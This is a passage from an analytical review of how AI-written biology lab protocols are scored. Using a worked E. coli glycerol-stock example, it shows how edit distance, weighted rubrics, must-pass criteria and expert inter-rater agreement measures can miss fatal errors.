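With a shuffled list, GPT-4 chose almost all the right functions but had an edit distance of 0.72. This is possible because precision and recall ignore order. For a reference of 17 calls, its precision and recall correspond to an answer of about 16 calls, 15 of them in the reference. Correcting the wrong and missing calls takes about two edits, but a distance of 0.72 means about twelve. The other ten must come from order, and five misplaced calls would be enough to account for them, since moving a call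 takes a deletion and an insertion.

This estimate is rough because the distance varied a lot between the five runs (standard deviation 0.31). The distance also has no upper limit, so a few very long answers could have raised the average.

The drop after shuffling shows that the order of the teacher's list reveals some of the answer. GPT-4 tends to define functions in the order the protocol uses them. In a published example about precipitating DNA with ethanol, the eight functions on the list are in the same order as the eight lines of the reference. Someone who knew no biology could copy the list from top to bottom and get 100% precision, 100% recall and an edit distance of 0.

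Shuffling the list of functions removes this clue. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on it more than GPT-4 did, since its next-step accuracy fell by 29 points and GPT-4's fell by 14. With a shuffled list, GPT-3.5 found 86% of the functions, but its edit distance of 0.95 was hardly better than an empty answer would get.

Edit distance can also favor incomplete protocols. Llama left out more than half of each protocol and still got a better distance than GPT-4. An omitted call counts as one edit, while a misplaced call can count as two, so a short fragment in the right order can score better than a nearly complete protocol with its steps jumbled, even though neither would be much use in the lab.

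O'Donoghue and colleagues also gave 32 next-step questions with shuffled lists to an undergraduate in biomedical sciences, who had internet access and unlimited time. The student got 55% right, about the same as GPT-4. With one person and 32 questions, the margin of error is about 17 points either way. Even so, someone who could look everything up would be unlikely to miss nearly half of these questions if each had only one sensible answer. Some of the "wrong" answers were probably acceptable next steps that differed from the reference.

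### The glycerol protocol as pseudocode

The table shows how the three altered versions score against the pseudocode at the start of this section. The last column shows how many argument values match the reference exactly when calls are paired by function name.

| Version | Does it work? | Precision | Recall | Normalised edit distance | Identical argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | No | 100% | 100% | 0 | 14 of 15 |
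| Missing glycerol | At first, then worse with each thaw | 100% | 83% | 1/6 = 0.17 | 12 of 12 |
| Reordered | Yes | 100% | 100% | 2/6 = 0.33 | 15 of 15 |

Edit distance ranks the three versions in exactly the wrong order. The wrong-temperature version gets a perfect score on every function measure because 73 °C is an argument and the functions haven't changed. The reordered version does worst because exchanging `Transfer` and `Add` takes two substitutions, which gives a score of 2/6. Freezing the vial before mixing would get the same score, although that swap is a real mistake.

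Next-step accuracy penalizes the reordered version slightly less. A student who prefers to add the glycerol first gets step 3 wrong, but then sees the correct line, gets the remaining steps right, and scores 5/6. A student who forgets the glycerol also scores 5/6. A student who would incubate at 73 °C scores 6/6.

Only the argument scores can detect the wrong temperature, and it barely lowers them. One value in 15 is different, so even a strict count of identical values gives 93%. The measures that O'Donoghue and colleagues used are less sensitive to this error. SciBERTScore has the same weakness as BERTScore and hardly varies. Whole protocols by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 81.8 and 82.8, with or without shuffling and error messages, and Llama-2, which missed half the functions, got 81.3 with a shuffled list. BLEU has the opposite problem, because it already counts nearly every value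 as a mismatch and one more makes little difference. GPT-4's argument values scored only about 0.11 out of 1, perhaps partly because a value like "37 °C" is too short to contain the runs of three and four words that BLEU compares.

Pseudocode makes it easier to check settings against safe ranges, because a setting such as incubation temperature has its own label and a program can read the number directly. Free text would need some interpretation first. Li and colleagues' system stores quantities in a form that suits this check, with the number kept next to the original wording.

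### An extra wash and too little salt

In the ethanol example, the reference has eight calls: add salt, add ethanol, mix, freeze, spin, remove the liquid, dry the DNA pellet and dissolve it. The student's answer has the same eight in the same order, plus four more before the drying step, which add ethanol to the pellet, mix, spin and remove the liquid again. These extra calls wash out leftover salt. Many laboratories include this wash, but it lowers precision to 67% and raises the edit distance from 0 to 0.5.

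The answer also contains a serious error. The reference adds one tenth of a volume of 3 M sodium acetate, which brings the mixture to about 0.27 M. The student adds the same volume of a 0.3 M solution, which gives only about 0.03 M. It probably used the final concentration in place of the stock concentration. Salt helps make the DNA insoluble, so with a tenth of the intended amount, much of the DNA could stay in the liquid and be discarded with it. The function measures don't detect this error. In the argument scores, the concentration is one value among many, and the name of the salt still matches the reference.

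A harmless difference can count as much as a harmful one. The original protocol calls for 2–3 volumes of ethanol. The teacher wrote "2" and the student wrote "2.5", so their values don't match even though both are within the range.

### Hints, synonyms and a model's answer key

The function list helps the student even after shuffling. If the list includes `Add` with an argument for glycerol, the student can easily infer that glycerol goes into the tube. The student is therefore unlikely to produce the version without glycerol in this test, although a model writing a protocol without the list might well do so. Function definitions also include the names of the arguments, so high scores for argument names (GPT-4's recall was 95% on whole protocols) mostly show that the student can copy them.

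O'Donoghue and colleagues ran another test that gives some idea of how much the list helps. They mixed the functions for one protocol with functions from several others and asked the model to pick out the ones it needed. GPT-4's precision was 49% when the other protocols were random and 33% when they were on similar topics. The researchers suggest that some of these errors are unfair, because `Mix` and `MixSubstance` mean the same thing but picking the one from the wrong protocol counts as a mistake. Similar protocols contain more of these near-duplicates, which would explain the lower score. But the undergraduate reached 88% precision when the other protocols were random, so near-duplicates can explain only part of GPT-4's result.

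The list can also stop a student from writing something correct. In the ethanol example, the function for adding ethanol has an argument for volume but none for concentration. Laboratories usually wash with 70% ethanol because pure ethanol dissolves salt poorly, but the student had no proper place to put the concentration.

GPT-4 also wrote most of the answer key. One scientist corrected it, but GPT-4 chose the functions and how they divide up the protocol. If it had defined a single function for adding any liquid to a tube, the reordered version of the glycerol protocol would have an edit distance of 0. BioProt and its answers have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

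### A fixed list of actions

Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024), in *ProtoMed-LLM*, object that BioPlanner invents a new set of functions for each protocol, so the same action appears under different names. They argue that biology laboratories use a limited repertoire of actions and that one list can therefore serve for all protocols. Theirs has 17 entries:

- ten basic actions, such as `Transfer`, `Centrifuge`, `Vortex`, `SetTemp` and `Wait`;
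- four larger procedures that would otherwise take many lines (`PCR`, `Gel`, `Culture` and `Dilute`);
- three labels for text that doesn't fit, for example because it isn't in English.

The model under test and GPT-4 both receive the full protocol and translate it into pseudocode using this list, choosing their own arguments. A third model, Llama-3, compares the two translations and gives marks from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including coherence and coverage. Yi and colleagues also calculate edit distance and argument scores. Their dataset, BIOPROT 2.0, has 300 protocols.

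This test differs from BioPlanner's because the student is given every step and doesn't have to plan. A model with little knowledge of biology could do well by following the text closely, since a faithful translation copies details such as a temperature of 73 °C from the original protocol.

The fixed list unexpectedly helps with the glycerol example because it has no separate entries for adding and transferring. A natural translation is `Transfer`, `Culture`, `Transfer`, `Transfer`, `Vortex`, `SetTemp`. The reordered version gives the same sequence, so its edit distance is 0, while freezing before mixing still gives a distance of 2/6. But the list also allows different translations of the same protocol. Another model could translate the incubation as `SetTemp` followed by `Wait`, which adds two edits, and the glycerol step as `Dilute`, which adds a third. The two translations would then be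 0.5 apart.

Yi and colleagues tested 11 models against GPT-4, with and without the fixed list, and concluded that the list improves most scores. The evidence is mixed at best. With the list, argument precision was higher for nine of the 11 models, but edit distance was worse for all 11, though only slightly for some. Llama-3 gave ten of them lower marks with the list. Gemini 1.5 averaged 3.05 with the list and 4.11 without it. One possible reason is that two models working from the list often translate the same step differently, as in the glycerol example.

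The edit distances without the list are also surprisingly low, at about 0.2 for several models. Two models that make up their own function names would rarely choose identical ones, so the calculation probably counts similarly spelled names as partial matches. If so, these figures are not comparable with BioPlanner's.

With the list, GPT-4o scored highest of the 11 models at 4.06, followed by Cohere's Command R+ at 3.94. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4, so they may favour a model from the same company. When Llama-3 instead compared the translations with the original protocols, Command R+ scored 4.50, GPT-4 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.46, effectively a tie. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's version may not be the right answer and that they took four of the six criteria from a method for grading summaries.

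### Human answer keys and better records

More recent work still uses a fixed list of actions, but of a different length. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes a robotic biologist, lists 13 actions, and Li and colleagues use 26. A short list reduces problems with synonyms but moves more of the protocol into the arguments, where scoring is weakest.

In *ProtoAct*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use 30 actions and replace the model-written answer key with a human one. They annotated 22 cell-culture protocols by hand, and experts reviewed the annotations. They divided 103 written steps into 962 function calls. They also recorded conditions that must hold before the next action, such as a centrifuge having stopped or cells having reached a certain state. If the glycerol protocol said "incubate until the broth is cloudy", a robot following the wrong-temperature version would wait indefinitely,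 because the broth would stay clear.

Seven models translated 20 of these protocols. GPT-5.3 did best, with an edit distance of 0.09 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95. The gap between this result and GPT-4's 0.72 in BioPlanner doesn't measure progress, because GPT-5.3 had the full protocol and annotated examples to work from. The test also hardly separates the seven models, whose distances range from 0.09 to 0.17. With about 44 function calls per protocol, a distance of 0.09 still means roughly four edits, and the score doesn't show whether any of them would ruin the cells.

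In *Hierarchically Encapsulated Representation for Protocol Design in Self-Driving Labs*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to the harder task of designing a protocol from its goal. Their test set has 140 protocols, chosen to differ from the rest of their collection so that a model can't just retrieve a close match. They merge functions that belong to the same operation and have the same inputs, outputs and setting names, even if the details differ. This leaves 304 operations for genetics and 100 for ecology, far more than the 17 of Yi and colleagues. In their comparison, a designer modelled on BioPlanner beat plain retrieval but lost to designers that used the merged operations. The scoring uses much the same structure as the winning designers, which may have given them an advantage.

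Shi and colleagues score six aspects of a protocol separately, including its operations, its devices, its order and the materials it produces along the way. The materials score helps most in the glycerol example. Suppose a record lists what is in the vial after each step, and the score is the number of entries two records share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. The reordered version differs from the reference only in the entry for step 3, when the vial holds glycerol but no culture, so it scores 5/7 (0.71). The version without glycerol has a different material from step 4 onwards and scores 3/8 (0.38). The reordered protocol, which is correct, now scores higher than the one with a missing step. The wrong-temperature version still scores 1 unless the person writing the record knows enough microbiology to note that the cells are dead.

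## Expert grading with a rubric

A microbiologist who reads the version with the wrong temperature will see at once that it kills the culture. No automatic measure so far can do this reliably. But a verdict like "this won't work" is hard to compare across hundreds of protocols and several graders, so evaluators give experts a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or weights. The grader can give one overall grade, add up points for separate criteria, or start from full marks and deduct for each defect.

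### One overall grade

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, used an overall grade to test Coscientist, a GPT-4 system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. They asked its web-search module and several plain language models how to synthesise seven compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and graded the answers on this scale:

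- 5: very detailed and chemically accurate
- 4: detailed and accurate, but without quantities
- 3: correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure
- 2: extremely vague or unfeasible
- 1: incorrect, or didn't follow the instructions

Scores below 3 counted as failures. GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for four of the compounds and was the only system to reach 3 for ibuprofen.

A scale like this works well for fatal errors. The wrong-temperature version is as detailed as the reference, but it isn't correct, so it gets a 2 or a 1 no matter how good the other five steps are. The reordered version gets a 5. The missing-glycerol version is harder to place because it is neither correct nor quite unfeasible, and two graders could easily disagree about it. Boiko and colleagues call the labelling "inherently subjective".

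A single number also doesn't show why an answer got a low grade. GPT-3.5 with web search did worse than GPT-4 mainly because it didn't follow formatting instructions, but this scale doesn't distinguish that from bad chemistry. Liu and colleagues' ProtoAct study uses a similar scale with half points, but its grader (a language model) also has to list the strengths and main problems of each answer, which makes the grade easier to check.

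### Criteria from real changes to protocols

Separate criteria let anyone trace a lost point to its cause. The most relevant example for protocols is BenchBench-Protocol, by Sivakumar and colleagues at Benchling, which makes software that laboratories use to record their work. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling. They turned each difference into a question and a set of weighted criteria, which also cover how the change affects later steps.

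At least two reviewers, each with a PhD and three years' experience as a scientist, rated each task. The final set contains only tasks they rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" for the relevance and soundness of the question, the accuracy of the rubric, and overall quality. The 149 tasks draw on 96 protocols, and 14 are in microbiology.

The model gets the question, the published protocol and internet access, and answers in free text. Each criterion earns 0, 1 (partial credit) or 2 (full credit), and the overall score is

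score = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of (weight × 2)

A task of this kind might adapt the glycerol protocol for a lab that has only 60% glycerol and still wants 1 mL at 25%. The answer is 0.42 mL of glycerol and 0.58 mL of culture. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 3 to the glycerol volume, 2 to the culture volume, and 1 to the advice that the thicker liquid needs more mixing. A model that works out 0.42 mL but changes nothing else gets 6 of 12 points, or 50%. The resulting vial would contain about 27% glycerol.

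Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of 59.2% over ten attempts per task. The other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Counting only Opus 5's best attempt at each task would raise its score to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to recognise which attempt was best.

Some of the differences between models have little to do with biology, because refusals and badly formatted answers scored zero. Formatting failures made up 12% of GLM 5.2's answers. Excluding them would raise its average from 36.9% to about 42% and move it from eighth place to fifth, assuming they fell on tasks of average difficulty.

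In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's own account of the project, Singhal describes the typical mistakes. Models accepted a measurement without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

### What real changes add, and what they leave out

Someone who invents a question about glycerol stocks will probably ask about something in a textbook. Scientists change protocols for practical reasons, such as which reagents they have, which instruments they can use and how the last attempt went. A recorded change shows that the problem came up in real work. It also shows which other steps the scientist had to adjust, which a question writer could easily forget.

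However, a recorded change isn't necessarily the right answer. Laboratories sometimes swap a reagent just because they have run out of it. Singhal says the company had to learn to separate such idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning, and the expert review should have removed many of the bad cases.

Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. The largest groups are auditing a plan (38), interpreting a result (35) and troubleshooting (29). A high score is therefore better evidence that a model gives good advice about a protocol than that it can write a whole one.

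Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No human experts attempted the tasks, so nobody knows whether 59.2% is poor or close to what a good colleague would get. They chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on routine adjustments. Models also couldn't ask clarifying questions, and the benchmark doesn't cover laboratory results.

### How a sum hides a fatal error

Suppose an expert applies the same 0–2 scale to the glycerol protocol, with weights of 3 for growth conditions, 3 for glycerol, 2 for volumes and 2 for storage. The maximum score is then 20 points. The table also includes the one-line protocol from the first section, "Grow *E. coli* overnight, bring it to 25% glycerol, freeze at -80 °C".

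| Version | Growth | Glycerol | Volumes | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 20 (100%) |
| Wrong temperature | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 (70%) |
| Missing glycerol | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 (70%) |
| One line | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 13 (65%) |

The rubric scores the reordered version correctly, which is an improvement on step alignment and edit distance. But the wrong-temperature version gets 70% even from a strict grader who gives nothing for growth conditions. A more lenient grader might give partial credit for the correct time and shaking speed, which would bring the total to 85%. The one-line version scores lowest, although it is enough for an experienced microbiologist.

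*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, presents 750 life-science research tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs. A response passes a task if it "meets or exceeds" 70% of the available points. By that rule, the protocol that kills the bacteria passes and the one-line protocol fails.

Heavier weights can't solve this problem in general. For one failed criterion to push an otherwise perfect answer below 70%, it must carry more than 30% of the weight, and at most three criteria can weigh that much. LifeSciBench rubrics average 25 criteria. If all 25 had equal weight, an answer could fail any seven of them and still pass with 72%.

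### LifeSciBench: score and pass rate

LifeSciBench covers seven categories of work, one of which includes protocols. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks also wrote 19,020 grading criteria. Under their guidelines, each criterion should test a single point, and a grader should be able to mark it as satisfied or not from the response alone. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and over 96% of their ratings were favourable on each of four questions about quality.

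| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, which leads the table, is OpenAI's own life sciences model. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says the company reports both figures because an answer can be useful without being complete. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed on fewer than a fifth of its attempts.

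The pass rate is good at identifying answers with many gaps, but not answers with a single fatal error. One published task asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Each piece must end in a short overhang that fits the next one. The rubric totals 100 points and gives 6 for the overhang on each primer, the short strand of DNA that defines one end of a piece. An otherwise correct plan with one wrong overhang would score 94, even though two ends wouldn't fit together and the assembly would probably fail.

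In another task, the question is whether a mouse study provides enough evidence to support an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The correct conclusion, that it doesn't, is worth 5 of 72 points. An answer that listed every weakness of the study and then reached the wrong conclusion would score 93%.

### Deductions in BioMARS 2.0

*BioMARS 2.0* awards points for coverage and deducts points for defects. The researchers compared their protocol-writing system with FlashRAG, a general toolkit for answering questions from retrieved documents. They ran both on 47 tasks with four language models, producing 376 protocols. Software helped score each protocol against a checklist based on the request and a source article, and experts reviewed the assessments and confirmed the final scores.

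| Part | Points | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 | Points for each required function, minus 2 for each unrelated one |
| Accuracy | 30 | Minus 1, 2 or 4 for each defect |
| Logic | 20 | Minus 1, 2 or 3 for each defect, such as a wrong order |
| Structure | 10 | Five criteria about the document, up to 2 points each |
| Detail | 10 | Share of the relevant parameters that the protocol retains |

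The wrong-temperature version has one accuracy defect. The maximum deduction for that is 4 points, which leaves a score of 96. It might lose a little more if the grader also treats 37 °C as a parameter that the protocol failed to retain, although the rules assign each defect to only one part. Eight of the most serious accuracy defects would use up the 30 points for accuracy, but the protocol could still score close to 70.

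These are the average scores:

| Language model | FlashRAG | BioMARS | Tasks on which BioMARS scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 86.7 | 40 of 47 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 94.7 | 44 of 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0 | 93.9 | 40 of 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.5 | 90.1 | 42 of 47 |

The version with the wrong temperature would score higher than every average in the table. An average of 94.7 is therefore possible even if many of the protocols contain a fatal error, though it doesn't show that any do.

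Comparing BioMARS with FlashRAG is more informative. BioMARS scored 7 to 11 points higher on accuracy, equivalent to about two or three fewer of the most serious defects per protocol. In one task, growing retinal tissue from mouse cells, the BioMARS protocol specified 5% oxygen for the first ten days and 20% after that, while FlashRAG's left out the oxygen level.

"Accuracy" here means fidelity to the source article, so the score partly measures agreement with a reference. A glycerol stock at 15% could lose points if the source article used 25%. This scoring favours a system like BioMARS, which plans each step from quotations in the source.

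A second rubric in the same study, for turning protocol steps into robot commands, can deduct few points for a serious error. One step was to change the medium of mouse stem cells. DeepSeek's commands removed the old medium, added new medium and returned the dish to the incubator, but the new medium was meant for a different cell type. That error falls under "known arguments", worth 25 of 100 points, so the step could lose all 25 and still score 75, even though the cells might no longer be usable as stem cells.

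### Must-pass criteria, caps and penalties

If a protocol fails a must-pass criterion, its points for everything else stop counting. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, has a strict version of this rule. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. All others score

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" criteria met)

The argument for this rule is that partial credit would only reward fluency, because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written. The same is true of a protocol that kills the bacteria.

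*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, gives a score of 0 to code that breaks a project's existing tests. Code that lacks an essential property can still earn points, but only up to a cap, such as 60%. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, uses negative criteria instead. Its experts rate each criterion on a six-level scale, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before they assign points.

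The next table applies these ideas to the glycerol rubric. The two must-pass criteria are that the growth conditions don't kill the culture and that the frozen culture contains glycerol. The penalties are 10 points for killing the culture and 4 for a stock that deteriorates with each thaw.

| Rule | Reordered | Wrong temperature | Missing glycerol | One line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
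| Zero after a must-pass failure | 100% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Cap of 60% after a must-pass failure | 100% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Penalties | 100% | 20% | 50% | 65% |

All three remedies rank the two usable protocols above the two faulty ones. Only the penalties separate the wrong-temperature version from the missing-glycerol version, but someone has to choose their sizes, and 10 and 4 are fairly arbitrary.

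Whether glycerol should be a must-pass criterion depends on whether the lab will thaw the stock once or many times.

Mistakes in the rubric also distort scores more under such rules. If the criterion were "incubates at 37 °C", a protocol that used 30 °C would get zero, even though *E. coli* also grows at 30 °C, only more slowly. A criterion that accepted a range of suitable temperatures would avoid this.

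Neither BenchBench-Protocol nor BioMARS 2.0 has a must-pass rule, and LifeSciBench applies its pass mark only to the total. Zhang (2026), in *A chemically-aware validation framework for benchmarking large language models in materials synthesis*, does use one for laboratory protocols. His test concerns single-atom catalysts, materials that hold individual metal atoms apart on a support. An expert first decides whether a protocol has the right starting materials, the right support and the main steps in the right order. If it doesn't, the score for details is 0. If it does, each detail has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much it affects the product, and a numerical detail earns

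(its share of the total weight) × (1 − |generated value − literature value| / literature value)

The wrong-temperature version would pass Zhang's first check because its materials and steps are right. The formula would then remove almost all the credit for the growth temperature, since 73 °C is 97% higher than 37 °C. In kelvin, however, the difference is only 12% (346 against 310), so the protocol would keep 88% of that credit. A must-pass range for temperature would give the same result in either unit.

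Zhang also tried weights of 10, 2 and 1, as well as equal weights, and the ranking of the models didn't change. This suggests that comparisons between those models don't depend much on the weights, although the test set had only 29 protocols. The weights could still matter when someone has to decide about a single protocol.

Evaluators can also report a separate verdict alongside the sum. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics benchmark, awards up to 10 points in half-point steps and separately judges, based on designated criteria, whether the research question has been settled. For the wrong-temperature version, the result would be "70%, would not work". This is probably the most useful format for protocols because it gives partial credit while still showing that the protocol would fail.

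### Errors nobody foresaw

A must-pass criterion only helps if its author thought of the error. Suppose a model adds the step "Autoclave the culture at 121 °C for 15 minutes" after the overnight growth in the glycerol protocol. This kills all the cells, but the protocol still gets 20 out of 20 because the growth conditions, glycerol, volumes and storage are all correct. A protocol that freezes the vial before mixing also gets full marks. An expert would notice both errors but would have no criterion for deducting points.

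The best evidence on unforeseen errors comes from medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. They then scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Clinicians checked 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

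On all three benchmarks, the original and its faulty copy most often received the same score. HealthBench did best, but its rubrics still favored the original only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Wrong doses and thresholds, the closest medical equivalents of writing 73 °C for 37 °C in a lab protocol, were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed unanimously that they mattered.

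A language model applied the rubrics and may have caused some of the misses, but ties were also the most common result with two other graders. Farrow and colleagues conclude that whether a rubric catches an error depends mainly on whether any criterion covers the fact altered by the error.

They tried two remedies:

- Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. But the researchers knew in advance which errors to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as fabricated.
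- Checking each claim against a web search found about 78% of the inserted errors in a sample of pairs that had tied. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and it is unclear how many of those flags were correct.

Laboratory rubrics could be tested the same way. For *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, experts plant an error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous negative result. Models must then find the error. An evaluator could plant such errors in protocols that score well and check whether their rubric scores fall.

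Deductions and overall grades account for unexpected errors better than fixed criteria do, because the grader can object to anything. In BioMARS 2.0, an expert could count the autoclave step as an accuracy defect, but the protocol would still score 96. On Boiko and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale, it would get a 1 or a 2. A rubric with fixed criteria could get some of this benefit by ending with an open question, such as "Would this protocol work as written, and if not, which step fails?"

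### Valid answers that lose points

A criterion that requires "25% glycerol" would reject the recipes of Galloway Lab (20%) and Markelz Lab (15%), which both work. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, classes criteria that are stricter than the question as "rigid". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) also treats the omission of tolerances and acceptable variants as a flaw. Accepting a final concentration of 15–25% would fix the glycerol criterion.

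Accepting a range of values doesn't help when a protocol uses a different method. For example, a protocol for preserving a strain might use DMSO, another substance that protects cells during freezing. A criterion that asks for "a suitable protectant at a suitable concentration" would cover DMSO, but the grader needs more knowledge to apply it.

LifeSciBench has examples of both kinds of criterion. One criterion accepts any odds ratio from 11 to 13. Another, in a task about errors in a DNA analysis, gives 10 of 68 points for recommending one named software method. That method may well be the best, but an answer that recommended a sound alternative would lose all 10 points. LifeSciBench's reviewers checked that the rubrics required nothing the question didn't ask for, which should have caught the worst cases. But reviewers can more easily confirm that a listed answer is right than think of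 a good one that isn't listed.

Rubrics based on real changes have a similar problem because they start from what one scientist did. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that depend on an expert's sense of the "best" or "most likely" approach. They suggest that models lack this tacit knowledge, but several approaches may have been defensible, with the rubric favoring the one in the record. Having other experts attempt the tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If good biologists also lose points, the rubric is probably too narrow.

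## How far expert graders agree

Two microbiologists can score the same protocol differently with the same rubric. If a protocol for preparing a bacterial stock omits glycerol, one might give it partial credit because the vial works the first time, while the other gives it nothing because a stock has to last for years. Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent graders' scores or rankings of the same protocols match. When it is low, a protocol's grade depends heavily on who grades it.

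### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of protocols on which two graders give the same verdict. It looks too good when nearly every protocol gets the same verdict. Suppose two experts each judge 100 protocols, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They both pass 82 of them and both fail 2, so they agree on 84%. But two people who passed 90% at random, without reading anything, would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

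kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. The low value reflects a real problem, since one expert failed only two of the ten protocols that the other failed.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews of scientific papers were correct. For criticisms by human reviewers, pairs of experts agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same data. By the usual labels, agreement was "slight" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1. Kappa is the more useful of the two for someone who wants to catch a few bad protocols among many good ones.

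Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It also handles more than two graders and missing grades, and it can count grades that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between protocols rather than from the graders. Suppose one expert gives the reordered, missing-glycerol and wrong-temperature versions 95, 60 and 20 points, and a harsher colleague gives them 85, 50 and 10. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.97. If the same two people grade three good protocols, one giving 95, 93 and 91 and the other 85, 83 and 81, the gap is still 10 points but the ICC falls to 0.07. A low ICC can therefore mean that the graders disagree, or just that the protocols are about equally good. Another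 version of the ICC measures consistency, ignoring constant differences in severity, and would be 1 in both cases.

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how far apart the protocols' rank totals are. Suppose three experts rank the altered versions, and all put the reordered one first. Two put the wrong-temperature version last because its cells are dead. The third puts the missing-glycerol version last because nobody would notice the fault for a year. The rank totals are 3 for the reordered version, 7 for the missing-glycerol version and 8 for the wrong-temperature version. Their squared distances from the mean of 6 add up to 14, out of a possible 18, so W is 0.78.

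### ProtoPilot's blind ranking

The most relevant measurement for protocols comes from *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces ProtoPilot, a group of language-model agents that write protocols and convert them into robot commands. For each of 34 requests, three wet-lab scientists ranked protocols from ProtoPilot and six other systems without knowing which system had written each one. They put ProtoPilot first in 71% of the rankings and in the top three in 90%.

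W was 0.495, which Jiang and colleagues describe as moderate. That number is easy to misread, because three people who ranked at random would get a W of about 0.33. It is clearer to convert W into the average rank correlation between two of the raters, which is 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. For three raters the conversion is

(3*W* − 1) / 2 = (3 × 0.495 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.24

The scientists agreed weakly. Given any two protocols for the same request, two scientists would prefer the same one only about six times in ten, compared with five by chance.

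Much of the agreement may also concern only ProtoPilot's rank. If all three scientists had always ranked ProtoPilot first and ranked the other six systems at random, the average correlation would have been 0.375, higher than the measured value. They may have agreed very little on how to rank the other protocols for each request.

The three scientists also disagreed about how often ProtoPilot was best. One ranked it first for 28 of the 34 requests, another for 31, and the third for only 13. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to "individual stringency thresholds", but that doesn't explain a difference in rankings, because a strict grader who takes ten points off every protocol still puts them in the same order. The third scientist more likely valued something different, such as brevity, or noticed problems that the others missed. Even so, this scientist ranked ProtoPilot first nearly twice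 as often as any other system, so the disagreement doesn't overturn the main result.

### Ranking systems and judging one protocol

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a rank correlation of 0.93 across the seven systems between the experts' preferences and automatic scores from a seven-part rubric. They measured preference by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a system 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, and averages the results.

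With seven systems and no ties, a correlation of 0.93 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring systems. One pair must be LabScript-AI, which the experts ranked second, and BioProAgent, which came second on the rubric.

Rubric scores can closely match expert preferences even though the experts hardly agree with each other, because each system's preference score averages 102 rankings (34 requests, each ranked by three experts). Quirks of taste in single rankings mostly cancel out.

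The rubric scores are averages too, so they can rank two systems reliably even if the rubric is little better than a coin toss for choosing between two protocols. Suppose that each protocol's score is off by about 10 points at random, and that one system's protocols are really 3 points better than another's, close to ProtoPilot's 3.2-point lead over BioProAgent. With one protocol from each system, the rubric would put the better system ahead about 58% of the time. With 294 from each, the number of tasks in the study, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

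Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rubric is a reliable proxy for independent expert judgement. The evidence supports this for ranking systems, although with only seven systems the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.6. It doesn't show that the rubric would detect a fatal error in a single protocol. If every system wrote 73 °C instead of 37 °C in one protocol out of twenty and the rubric scores didn't reflect the error, their ranking would stay the same.

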